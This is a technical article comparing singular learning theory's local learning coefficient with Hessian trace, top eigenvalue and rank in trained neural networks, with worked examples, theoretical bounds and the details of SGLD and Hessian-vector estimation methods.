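# Learning-Coefficient Estimates Compared with Hessian Trace, Top Eigenvalue and Rank in Trained Neural Networks

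## What do the learning coefficient and the Hessian each measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) and the Hessian both describe how a neural network's loss behaves near its trained parameters. The Hessian comes from ordinary calculus and measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are partly redundant. It measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Researchers have proposed both as measures of a trained network's complexity, in the hope that simpler networks do better on unseen data.

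### The loss and its curvature

A network's behavior depends on d adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Each setting of the parameters is a point w in d-dimensional space, and the loss L(w) is the average error of the network's predictions at that point. Training changes w in small steps to reduce the loss. Ideally, it ends at a local minimum w*, where no nearby point has a lower loss.

Training loss averages over the examples the network trains on, while population loss averages over every example the data source could produce. Researchers can't compute the population loss of a real network, so they approximate it with the loss on a test set of held-out examples. The generalization gap is the difference between performance on training data and on unseen data. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as population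 loss minus training loss, and estimates it as test loss minus training loss.

At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so the shape of the surface first shows up in the second derivatives. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. Because the matrix is symmetric, it has d perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue hᵢ. A small step of length t along direction i raises the loss by about ½·hᵢ·t². At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, but some may be zero. Along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, the loss is either flat or rises more slowly than quadratically, for instance as t⁴. A minimum with such directions is called degenerate, and the minima of neural networks typically are.

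A network with a million parameters has a million eigenvalues, and comparing networks requires something shorter. Three summaries are common.

- The **trace** is the sum of the eigenvalues, or total curvature. If one adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every parameter, the loss rises on average by about ½·σ² times the trace.
- The **top eigenvalue**, often called sharpness, is the curvature in the steepest direction. It sets the worst damage that a small step of fixed length can do.
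- The **rank** is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, treat it as an effective dimension: the number of directions in which a small move changes the loss substantially.

Numerically computed eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so reporting a rank means choosing a threshold and counting the eigenvalues above it. MacKay's effective dimension, an older alternative, replaces this count with the sum of hᵢ/(hᵢ + s) over the eigenvalues hᵢ, for some small s. Eigenvalues far above s each add nearly 1 to the sum, those far below it add almost nothing, and the total never exceeds the rank.

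### The volume of low-loss parameters

The LLC starts from a volume. Draw a small ball around w*, pick a tolerance ε, and collect every point in the ball whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε goes to zero the set shrinks, and Watanabe's theory gives the form of the shrinkage:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this law to the neighborhood of a single minimum. The exponent λ is the LLC. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so about 35% of the volume remains after each halving if λ = 3/2, and about 84% if λ = 1/4. A low λ means that the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, as it does at a very degenerate minimum. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss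 set when one halves an already small error.

The whole number m is the multiplicity. In the simplest cases it equals 1 and the logarithm drops out. The two-parameter loss w₁²·w₂², which is zero along both axes, has m = 2. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 2·√ε·log(1/ε) + 4·√ε, so λ is 1/2, and the logarithm appears because the two lines of zero loss cross. The constant c contains everything that affects the size of the set but not how fast it shrinks, including curvature.

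### Small examples

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses several three-parameter losses that show how differently the learning coefficient and the Hessian can describe a minimum. Each loss reaches its minimum of zero at the origin.

Suppose L = a₁·w₁² + a₂·w₂² + a₃·w₃², with all three coefficients positive. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 2a₁, 2a₂ and 2a₃. The points with loss below ε fill an ellipsoid of volume (4π/3)·ε^(3/2)/√(a₁a₂a₃). Here λ is the exponent of ε, which is 3/2 for every choice of coefficients. When all three coefficients are 1, the trace is 6 and the top eigenvalue is 2. Raising a₁ to 100 increases the trace to 204 and the top eigenvalue to 200. The ellipsoid's volume becomes ten times smaller at every ε, but it still scales as ε^(3/2). For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against picturing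 the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

If the loss no longer depends on w₃, it becomes L = w₁² + w₂². Inside a ball of radius 1, the low-loss set is then a thin tube of radius √ε and length about 2. Its volume is close to 2π·ε, so λ = 1. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the exponent, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

The loss L = w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ depends on all three parameters, but only weakly on w₂ and w₃ near zero. The low-loss set extends to about √ε along the first axis and ε^(1/4) along each of the others. The product of these widths scales as ε¹, so λ is again 1. But the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at w = 0, so the Hessian there has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The loss L = w₁², taken as a function of the same three parameters, has the same Hessian at zero but λ = 1/2, so no formula that takes only the Hessian as input can give the LLC in general.

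Suppose the unused parameter has a tiny curvature, so that L = w₁² + w₂² + 0.001·w₃². The trace rises only from 4 to 4.002, but the rank rises from 2 to 3 and λ from 1 to 3/2. At tolerances ε well above 0.001, the low-loss set still runs the whole length of the ball, and its volume falls in proportion to ε, as it would if λ were 1. The volume scales with the true exponent, 3/2, only at much smaller tolerances. In real networks, a sampler explores the neighborhood of w* at some finite scale, so its estimate, the estimated LLC or λ̂, need not equal the exact λ.

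| Loss in three parameters | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3/2 |
| 100·w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 204 | 200 | 3 | 3/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² + 0.001·w₃² | 4.002 | 2 | 3 | 3/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

### Why anyone took them for measures of complexity

Interest in curvature grew out of the idea of flat minima. In 1994 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, reasoned that a sharp minimum requires weights written to many digits, whereas a flat one tolerates rounding. A flat minimum thus takes fewer bits to write down, and by the principle of minimum description length a network with a shorter description should generalize better. Their flat minimum was a large connected region of nearly constant error, which is closer to a volume than to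 a second derivative. The Hessian moved to the center later. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared networks trained on small batches of examples with networks trained on large ones, and characterized the large-batch minima by their many large positive eigenvalues. Computing those eigenvalues was too expensive, so they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. For a shallow convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their sharpness score was about 29 with small batches and 707 with large ones, and test accuracy was 80.0% against 77.3%. (They call that drop in test accuracy the "generalization gap", a different use of the phrase from the one above.)

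The reason for treating the LLC as a measure of complexity comes from the Bayesian free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over the parameters in some region. With n examples, a parameter setting w has a weight of about e^(−n·L(w)), so only settings whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the minimum contribute much. By the volume law, these settings fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. Taking the negative logarithm gives n·L(w*) + λ·log n, plus smaller terms, where the first term measures misfit and the second measures complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, where the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, λ is d/2 and the second term is the penalty on parameter count in the Bayesian information criterion. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, shows that λ replaces d/2 for singular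 models. Curvature affects the free energy only through terms that do not grow with n.

Both lines of thought come from the idea of description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the minimum description length principle to singular models, and the LLC appears in its formula for code length. In experiments on the Pythia language models, LLC estimates correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far the networks could be compressed.

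### Three questions about trained networks

The small examples allow almost any relationship between the learning coefficient λ and the Hessian measures. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the rank can never exceed 2λ, but this doesn't limit the trace or the top eigenvalue. Whether the measures correlate in practice depends on which minima training reaches. It also depends on the estimates of λ, because a sampler working at a finite scale may respond to curvature that doesn't affect the exact λ.

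**Do they mark the same changes during training?** λ might mark changes during training because of how it enters the free energy. Suppose one minimum has a loss lower by 0.001 than another, and a λ higher by 5. The lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.001·n and the higher λ raises it by 5·log n, so the Bayesian posterior favors the simpler minimum until n reaches about 54,500 and then switches. Hoogland and colleagues apply this by analogy to ordinary training, where they place the boundaries between developmental stages at plateaus in the estimated LLC. They expect the Hessian to be less informative, because the trace and top eigenvalue leave out degenerate directions and the rank does not distinguish a quartic direction from a flat one. But a network's curvature will often change too when it moves to a different kind of minimum, so this expectation needs testing by measuring both on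 the same training runs.

A well-known weakness of curvature as a guide to generalization is that it can change while the network's function stays the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) points out that in networks of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged. For example, the loss (w₁·w₂ − 1)² depends only on the product w₁·w₂, which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but the Hessian trace is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. The LLC is 1/2 at both points, and Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters it. The empirical evidence on sharpness is also mixed, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that many recent studies find a poor correlation with generalization.

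A theorem supports the LLC, but it is narrower than the LLC's reputation suggests. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that the expected test loss of Bayesian prediction is, to leading order, the lowest achievable loss plus λ/n. The expected training loss is the lowest achievable loss plus (λ − 2ν)/n, where ν is a second quantity called the singular fluctuation. The expected generalization gap is the difference between the two, 2ν/n, so even in the Bayesian setting λ governs the test loss but not the gap. Ordinary training also returns a single network, whereas Bayesian prediction averages over many, and Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the link to generalization holds outside the Bayesian case.

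Cheng and colleagues find that sharpness measured with larger perturbations often explains generalization much better than the Hessian, which describes only infinitesimal ones. The sampler that estimates the LLC also moves a finite distance from w*. If λ̂ predicts generalization better than the trace does, this could be due as much to the distance at which it samples the loss as to any sensitivity to degeneracy.

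## What relation between them does theory predict?

At a local minimum, the rank of the Hessian confines the learning coefficient to an interval. For a network with d parameters whose Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Each direction in which the loss has nonzero curvature adds exactly 1/2 to λ. The other d − r directions, where the curvature is zero, add a total of between 0 and (d − r)/4. No such bound holds for the trace or the top eigenvalue, because both change when the weights or the loss are rescaled, while λ does not.

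### Why λ is at least half the rank

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues sketched a proof of the lower bound in a footnote of *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), and Muta and Imaizumi later developed it into a rigorous theorem. The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU satisfy this assumption, but rectified linear units do not because they have a corner at zero.

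The proof starts by separating the curved directions from the rest. Subtract a constant so that the loss at w* is zero, and rotate the axes so that r coordinates, called u, run along the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, and the other d − r, called v, along those with eigenvalue zero. Now hold v at some small value and look for the u that minimizes the loss. Because the loss curves upward in every u direction, there is exactly one such point nearby, and it moves smoothly as v changes. If one measures u from that moving point, the loss has no first-order term in u, and a further smooth stretching of u turns the remaining dependence on u into a plain sum of squares:

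L = u₁² + … + u_r² + g(v)

This result is called the splitting lemma. The remainder g(v) is the lowest loss available at each v. It is never negative, and its value and all its first and second derivatives are zero at v = 0.

The new coordinates are usually curved, so plotting the loss along straight lines in the Hessian's zero-eigenvalue directions can make a minimum look less degenerate than it is. For example, the loss (x − y²)² has a Hessian with eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin. Along the y axis the loss rises as y⁴, which suggests a quartic remainder, but the loss is zero along the whole curve x = y². In the coordinates u = x − y² and v = y, the loss is u², so the remainder vanishes and λ is 1/2.

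The change of coordinates does not affect λ, because near w* it multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which does not change the exponent of ε.

Since g(v) is never negative, every point with loss below ε also has u₁² + … + u_r² below ε. The points that meet this weaker condition form an r-dimensional ball of radius √ε, extended over a fixed range of v, so their volume is proportional to ε^(r/2). V(ε) is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2). If λ were smaller than r/2, V(ε) would exceed this bound for small enough ε, so λ is at least r/2.

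Muta and Imaizumi finish the proof with this kind of comparison. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues finish it differently and get a slightly stronger result. They cite Watanabe's result that learning coefficients add when a loss is the sum of two functions of separate variables. The Bayesian integral of e^(−n·L) then factors into an integral over u and an integral over v, each of which shrinks as its own power of n. Hence λ equals r/2 plus the learning coefficient of g. Any information in λ beyond the rank comes from the remainder g, and if g is zero throughout a neighborhood, λ is exactly r/2.

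Muta and Imaizumi also use the inequality to bring λ into a theorem related to generalization. The theorem gives an upper bound, with exponent 2λ, on the covering number, the number of small balls needed to cover all the loss functions a network can produce near a global minimum. Their proof first derives the bound with exponent r, then replaces r with 2λ, which is never smaller. The theorem therefore supports the rank as a measure of complexity at least as strongly as it supports λ.

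### Why the remainder adds at most a quarter per direction

The upper bound appears in a blog post by Bushnaq (2024), *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*. The post first gave a weaker bound, with (d − r)/3 in place of (d − r)/4, until Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement. The two bounds differ in whether they allow the remainder to begin with cubic terms.

The lowest-order part of the remainder g cannot be cubic. A cubic term changes sign when v becomes −v, so if it were the lowest-order part, g would be negative on one side of w*, and w* would not be a minimum. The remainder therefore starts at fourth order or later, unless it is zero everywhere nearby.

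So close to w*, g(v) is at most C·‖v‖⁴ for some constant C. All points where the squares add up to less than ε/2 and C·‖v‖⁴ is less than ε/2 have loss below ε. These points extend about ε^(1/2) in each of the r curved directions and about ε^(1/4) in each of the others, so their volume is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d − r)/4). V(ε) is at least this large, so λ can't exceed r/2 + (d − r)/4. Bushnaq gets the same result from the Bayesian integral by rescaling the curved directions by n^(1/2) and the others by n^(1/4).

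Bushnaq had not found the upper bound in the literature but said it might be there. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the same bound in a different form, λ ≤ (d + r)/4, for any loss that lies between two constant multiples of a sum of squared analytic functions. Squared error on a finite dataset has this form wherever a network with analytic activations fits every example exactly.

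The two bounds are closer together when the minimum is less degenerate. In a network with a million parameters, a rank of 990,000 places λ between 495,000 and 497,500, while a rank of 1,000 places it only between 500 and 250,250. When the intervals are this wide, a minimum with lower rank can have the larger λ. For example, with four parameters, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ + w₄⁴ has rank 1 and λ = 5/4, while w₁² + w₂² has rank 2 and λ = 1. The rank alone determines which of two minimizers has the larger λ only if their intervals don't overlap.

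### Where λ falls between the bounds

λ reaches the upper bound when the loss rises quartically in every direction that lacks curvature. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives an exact formula that includes this case. Suppose that the model's log-likelihood responds to the d − r degenerate parameters only at order k, so that the loss responds at order 2k. Under a further condition of linear independence, λ = r/2 + (d − r)/(2k). Setting k = 2 gives the upper bound, and as k grows λ falls toward r/2. Kurumadani reads the formula as a count of parameters in which each degenerate one counts for 1/k of an ordinary one.

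One of Kurumadani's examples is an equal mixture of two coins, each tossed twice, where both coins are actually fair. One parameter shifts the average of the two biases, and the loss grows with its square. The other moves the biases apart while keeping their average fixed, and the loss grows only with its fourth power. With d = 2, r = 1 and k = 2, λ is 3/4. But the exact formula requires a condition that also forces the minimum to be an isolated point. Neural networks usually have whole surfaces of equally good parameters, so the formula will seldom apply to them directly.

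Directions along such a surface add nothing to λ. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, uses this to tighten the upper bound for networks whose activation functions are powers. Some rescalings of the weights in these networks leave the computed function unchanged. If s is the number of these symmetry directions, then λ ≤ (d − s + r)/4 at any parameter setting where no hidden unit is inactive (contributes nothing) or redundant (duplicates another). When the loss has curvature in every direction except the symmetry directions, r = d − s, so the upper and lower bounds are equal and λ = r/2. Graziani shows that in certain architectures this happens at every setting without inactive or redundant units, so the LLC can differ from half the rank only where such units exist.

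A single hidden unit can produce such a disagreement. Graziani considers a network that computes b·aᵏ·xᵏ, with weights a and b. Suppose the target output is zero, and the network matches it because a = 0 while b is not zero. The loss is then proportional to a²ᵏ near the minimum, and λ = 1/(2k), which is 1/4 for a squaring activation and 1/6 for a cubing one. The Hessian is the zero matrix in both cases.

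Lin gives a larger example, a statistical model with nine parameters and two hidden states, applied to records of 132 psychiatric patients. At the best-fitting parameters, λ is 7/2 and the rank is 7, so λ is exactly half the rank. Lin's approximation to the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is −275.9 with this λ and −280.8 with the usual d/2, against a true value of −273.2. Using half the rank instead of λ would have given the same improvement. But at parameter settings where the two hidden states coincide, the rank is 4 and λ is 3, which is more than half the rank and inside the interval from 2 to 3.25.

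### Why the trace and top eigenvalue have no such bound

Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies the Hessian's trace and every eigenvalue by 100, but changes only the constant in the volume law, not λ. A minimum with a given λ and at least one nonzero eigenvalue can therefore have any positive trace or any positive top eigenvalue. A positive trace implies only that the rank is at least 1 and λ is at least 1/2. If the trace is zero, the rank is also zero, so λ is at most d/4.

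Changes of coordinates have a similar effect. If A is the matrix of first derivatives of an invertible change of coordinates, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes AᵀHA. This can make individual eigenvalues as large or small as one likes, but it never changes how many are nonzero. The rank is therefore invariant, as λ is, so an inequality between them can hold in every coordinate system. Wang and colleagues call the rank more principled than the trace because it bounds the LLC from below.

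The trace may still follow λ closely within one family of networks. If the directions without curvature are completely flat and all the nonzero eigenvalues equal h, then λ = r/2 and the trace is h·r, or 2h·λ. This happens in a linear network that Muta and Imaizumi analyze, with five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, one output, and a target of zero. They set one of the three weight matrices to zero and let the other two pass signals straight through. Their formulas give λ = 1 when the last matrix is zero, 3/2 when the middle one is, and 5/2 when the first one is. (Their text prints 1/2 instead of 1, which would violate their own theorem, since the rank there is 2.) Every nonzero eigenvalue is 2, so the traces are 4, 6 and 10, in exact proportion to λ. Such a correlation holds only while the typical size of the eigenvalues stays the same.

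### Three solutions of one regression problem

In another example from Muta and Imaizumi, the measures do not match. The example is reduced-rank regression, in which a linear network maps its inputs to its outputs through a narrow hidden layer. This network has three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs. Its 26 parameters are the entries of a 2-by-3 matrix V, which holds the weights into the hidden layer, and a 10-by-2 matrix U, which holds the weights out of it. The network should copy the first input to the first output and set the other outputs to zero, so the target matrix T has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The loss is ‖UV − T‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of UV and T.

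This task needs only one hidden unit. The three minimizers below all use the first unit in the same way, with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. They differ in the spare unit:

- At minimizer A, the spare unit has an outgoing weight of 1, to the second output, and no incoming weights.
- At minimizer B, it has an incoming weight of 1, from the second input, and no outgoing weights.
- At minimizer C, it has no nonzero weights at all.

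All three compute the target exactly. The λ values in the table come from Muta and Imaizumi, and the other columns are new calculations, explained below.

| Minimizer | λ | Hessian rank | Interval for λ from the rank | Trace | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 14 | 7 to 10 | 32 | 4 |
| B | 10.5 | 21 | 10.5 to 11.75 | 46 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 6 to 9.5 | 26 | 4 |

The loss at each minimizer is zero, so small changes ΔU and ΔV raise it, to second order, by ‖ΔU·V + U·ΔV‖². The Hessian's rank is the number of entries of the product UV that such changes can alter to first order. At C, changing the first unit's outgoing weights alters the ten entries in the first column, and changing its incoming weights alters the three in the first row. These share one entry, so the rank is 12. At A, changing the spare unit's incoming weights also alters the second row, which adds two entries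 and brings the rank to 14. At B, changing the spare unit's outgoing weights also alters the second column, which adds nine entries to the 12 at C and brings the rank to 21.

For the trace, consider changing a single weight by t. Changing an outgoing weight of a hidden unit raises the loss by t² times the sum of that unit's squared incoming weights, and the reverse holds for an incoming weight. The corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian is twice the coefficient of t². Each hidden unit has ten outgoing and three incoming weights, so

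trace = 2·(10·‖V‖² + 3·‖U‖²)

where ‖V‖² and ‖U‖² are the sums of squared weights. At A, ‖V‖² = 1 and ‖U‖² = 2, which gives 32. At B the two values are swapped, which gives 46, and at C both are 1, which gives 26. Each nonzero eigenvalue is twice the sum of an eigenvalue of VᵀV and an eigenvalue of UUᵀ. The largest eigenvalue of each of these matrices is 1 at all three minimizers, so the top eigenvalue is always 4.

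The top eigenvalue thus doesn't indicate that λ is higher at B. The two rank bounds, however, prove that λ is higher at B than at A or C, because 10.5 is greater than both 10 and 9.5. They don't determine how λ at A compares with λ at C; the two values are in fact equal.

λ and half the rank part ways only at C, where the spare unit is completely disconnected. Half the rank accounts for 6, and the remainder has to supply the other 1. Let p stand for the spare unit's weights to the last nine outputs and q for its weights from the last two inputs. The remainder behaves like ‖p‖²·‖q‖², which is of fourth order. Lin proves that the learning coefficient of a product of functions of separate variables is the smaller of the two factors' coefficients. These are 9/2 for the nine weights in p and 1 for the two in q, so the remainder contributes 1.

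Shrinking the spare unit's outgoing weight s from 1 to 0 also moves the network from A to C without leaving the set of minimizers. The trace falls smoothly as 26 + 6s². Two eigenvalues equal to 2s² shrink to zero, and the rank drops from 14 to 12 when s reaches 0. A researcher tracking curvature along this path would report a steady flattening, even though the network's function does not change and its learning coefficient λ stays at 7.

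The weights can also be rescaled so that the trace gives the wrong order. Double every entry of U at minimizer A and halve every entry of V. The product UV is the same, and so are λ and the rank. But ‖U‖² is now 8 and ‖V‖² is 1/4, and the trace rises from 32 to 2·(2.5 + 24) = 53. The top eigenvalue rises from 4 to 8.5. Before the rescaling, A had a lower trace than B; now it has a higher one, although its λ is still lower. Larger factors push the trace up without limit. (Muta and Imaizumi keep all weights strictly between −2 and 2, so the doubled weights need a slightly larger range. This makes no difference to λ, which depends only on the immediate neighborhood of the minimizer.)

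When two networks differ in raw trace or top eigenvalue, part or all of the difference may come from how each distributes scale among its layers. This is a particular risk when comparing training methods or training steps that leave the weights at different sizes. Researchers designed normalized sharpness measures to remove this effect by accounting for the size of the weights. A simple version multiplies each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of the corresponding weight and sums the results. The sum is 4 at minimizer A, both before and after the rescaling, and it is also 4 at B and C. In this example, the normalization removes the dependence on scale but does not reflect the higher λ at B.

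## How are the estimates made, and when does the sampler return a function of the Hessian?

The bounds in the previous section concern the exact λ, which nobody can compute for an ordinary trained network. Experiments instead use λ̂, an estimate computed from a random walk around the trained parameters. Depending on the walk's settings, λ̂ can be close to half the Hessian's rank, close to a multiple of its trace, or somewhere in between.

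### From low-loss volume to average loss

In a space with millions of dimensions, measuring the low-loss volume directly is hopeless. Lau and colleagues instead draw random parameter settings near w*, with a preference for low loss, and record how far their loss exceeds the loss at w*. The probability density of a setting w is proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the training loss. The sampling strength nβ controls how strongly the draw favors low loss. The second term acts like a spring attached to w*, and the localization strength γ is its stiffness. The estimate is

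λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If there is no spring and the volume V(ε) is exactly c·ε^λ, the excess loss ε of a random sample has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·e^(−nβ·ε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers the exponent λ. For a sum of three squares, where λ = 3/2, samples drawn at nβ = 30 have an average excess loss of 0.05, however large the coefficients of the squares are.

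Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from the free energy. Watanabe showed that, at β = 1/log n, the average of n·L over such samples matches the free energy to leading order, and solving for λ gives the estimator. In the theory for a single minimum, the samples are confined to a small ball, but Lau and colleagues use the spring instead because it is easier to compute with. They conjecture that the estimate still converges to λ for suitable values of γ.

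To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that starts at w* and repeats the step

change in w = (η/2)·(−nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ·(w* − w)) + Gaussian noise of variance η

Here η is the step size and ∇L_batch is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. The gradient pulls the walk downhill, the spring term pulls it back toward w*, and the noise stops it from settling. One step takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. A sequence of steps is called a chain, and researchers usually average the loss over several chains, often after discarding an initial burn-in period.

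### Choosing the settings

With a million training examples, the theoretical choice β = 1/log n gives an nβ of about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found such high values impractical and set nβ to m/log m instead, where m is the batch size. For batches of 100, this is about 22.

One reason to keep nβ low is that batch gradients are noisy. If σ² is the variance of one component of the batch gradient and η is the step size, gradient noise contributes η·(nβ)²·σ²/4 times as much variance to each step as the noise the sampler adds deliberately. Keeping the walk stable at a higher nβ requires shrinking η roughly in proportion to 1/nβ, so this ratio still grows roughly in proportion to nβ. A high nβ also magnifies any error in the loss at w*. An error of 0.001 shifts λ̂ by 0.03 at nβ = 30 and by 72 at nβ = 72,000.

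The largest safe step size depends on the top eigenvalue. Along a direction with eigenvalue h, each step multiplies the average displacement from w* by 1 − (η/2)·(nβh + γ). The walk diverges if this factor falls below −1, which happens when η·(nβh + γ) is greater than 4. Lau and colleagues judge the step size by calculating how often an exact sampler would accept the same steps, and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. A lower average calls for smaller steps. (Their guide prints the two adjustments the wrong way round.)

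Smaller steps require longer chains. Along a direction with eigenvalue h, the spread of the samples takes about 1/(η·(nβh + γ)) steps to approach its final value. Flat directions take longest, at about 1/(ηγ) steps. With η = 0.001 and γ = 200, that is five steps. In their experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues used η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1, which gives five million steps, but their chains had at most 3,000. Over 3,000 steps, the samples spread along a flat direction about as far as they would in a converged chain with γ near 1,700. In such runs, the samples stay near their starting point mainly because the chain is short, and the stated γ has little effect.

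Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that keeps the chain from escaping to a better minimum. Lau and colleagues suggest values from 1 to 10 for troublesome cases and warn that a very large γ can overwhelm the gradient. Hoogland and colleagues found that batch size had a negligible effect among the sizes they tried. They also use the same random seed at every checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training), which makes the curve of λ̂ over training smoother.

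### How the sampler fails

If the step size is too large, the loss diverges and λ̂ becomes enormous or NaN. A chain that is too short makes λ̂ too low because the samples have not spread out fully. Lau and colleagues advise plotting the loss along the chain and discarding the samples drawn before it levels off, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

A chain can also reach a region where the loss is lower than at w*. This lowers the average excess loss and therefore λ̂, and both may become negative, although the exact λ is always positive. A stiffer spring, smaller steps or a shorter chain can prevent this, but the chain may then explore too little. Hoogland and colleagues plot the running value of λ̂ against the number of steps to spot all of these problems. They also check several earlier checkpoints, because settings that work on the finished network can make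 chains diverge earlier in training.

Negative estimates are a particular risk during training, when w* is usually not a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that for a linear loss with gradient g, an ideal sampler returns −(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a gradient of length 1 gives an estimate of −4.5.

Cai also trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The standard estimate averaged −3,161 after one pass through the training data, became positive after about nine passes, and reached 373 after a hundred. Much of that rise must come from the slope flattening out, so the rise is a poor guide to degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with strong enough localization, but they consider it an open problem why the method works away from a minimum.

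### Estimating the trace, top eigenvalue and rank

The Hessian H of a million-parameter network has a trillion entries, too many to compute and store routinely. The standard estimates of its trace, top eigenvalue and rank therefore use products Hv, where v is a vector. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) explain in *PyHessian* that Hv can be computed without forming H, because it is the gradient of the number ∇L·v. They report that this takes about as much computation as one ordinary gradient calculation.

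**Power iteration** finds the top eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction of greatest curvature, so the vector turns toward that direction, faster if the second eigenvalue is much smaller than the first. The user chooses the data and the number of repetitions. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative when the network is not at a minimum.

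**Hutchinson's method** estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. The diagonal entries of H count in full because each vᵢ² is 1, while the other entries cancel on average. For a two-by-two Hessian with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, vᵀHv is 7 when the two signs agree and 3 when they differ, so the average is 5, the exact trace. Wang and colleagues used 50 random vectors and 100 data samples and found that these choices mainly affected the noise, whereas the LLC needed careful tuning.

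**Polynomial rank estimation** counts the eigenvalues of H above a threshold. This count is the trace of a step function applied to H, where the function is 0 for eigenvalues below the threshold and 1 for those above it. Wang and colleagues approximate the step with a polynomial p and estimate the trace of p(H) with Hutchinson's method. A higher degree makes the step sharper but requires more Hessian-vector products. The user must also specify the range in which p is accurate. A wide range blurs the step, but an eigenvalue outside the range can make the estimate extremely large in magnitude.

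The threshold is the hardest choice in estimating rank, because the eigenvalues often show no clear gap between large and small. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 500 and an adaptive one of 7% of the largest eigenvalue. The fixed threshold stays the same throughout training but distinguishes poorly between eigenvalues early on, when they are small. With the adaptive threshold, the estimated rank can change just because the largest eigenvalue did. The two thresholds gave different curves, and Wang and colleagues considered the results inconclusive.

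| Estimate | Repeated operation | Repetitions used by Wang and colleagues | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ̂ | SGLD step | 800 (4 chains of 200) | η, nβ, γ, chain length, burn-in, batch size |
| Trace | Hessian-vector product | 50 | Number of vectors, amount of data |
| Top eigenvalue | Hessian-vector product | Until the value settles | Number of repetitions, amount of data |
| Rank | Hessian-vector product | 100 (one vector, degree 100) | Threshold, range, degree, number of vectors, amount of data |

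The number of repetitions doesn't translate directly into computing time, because the amount of data in each differs. Wang and colleagues say the trace takes a comparable amount of computation to the LLC, and the rank takes a constant multiple more than the trace. For a language model with about three million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues needed around 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor to estimate the LLC at every checkpoint, though they later reduced this to about two hours on Google's TPU chips by running fewer chains. They also argue that LLC estimation scales better than the Hessian, since the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the full Hessian grows with the square. This comparison holds for the full matrix, which the methods above never compute.

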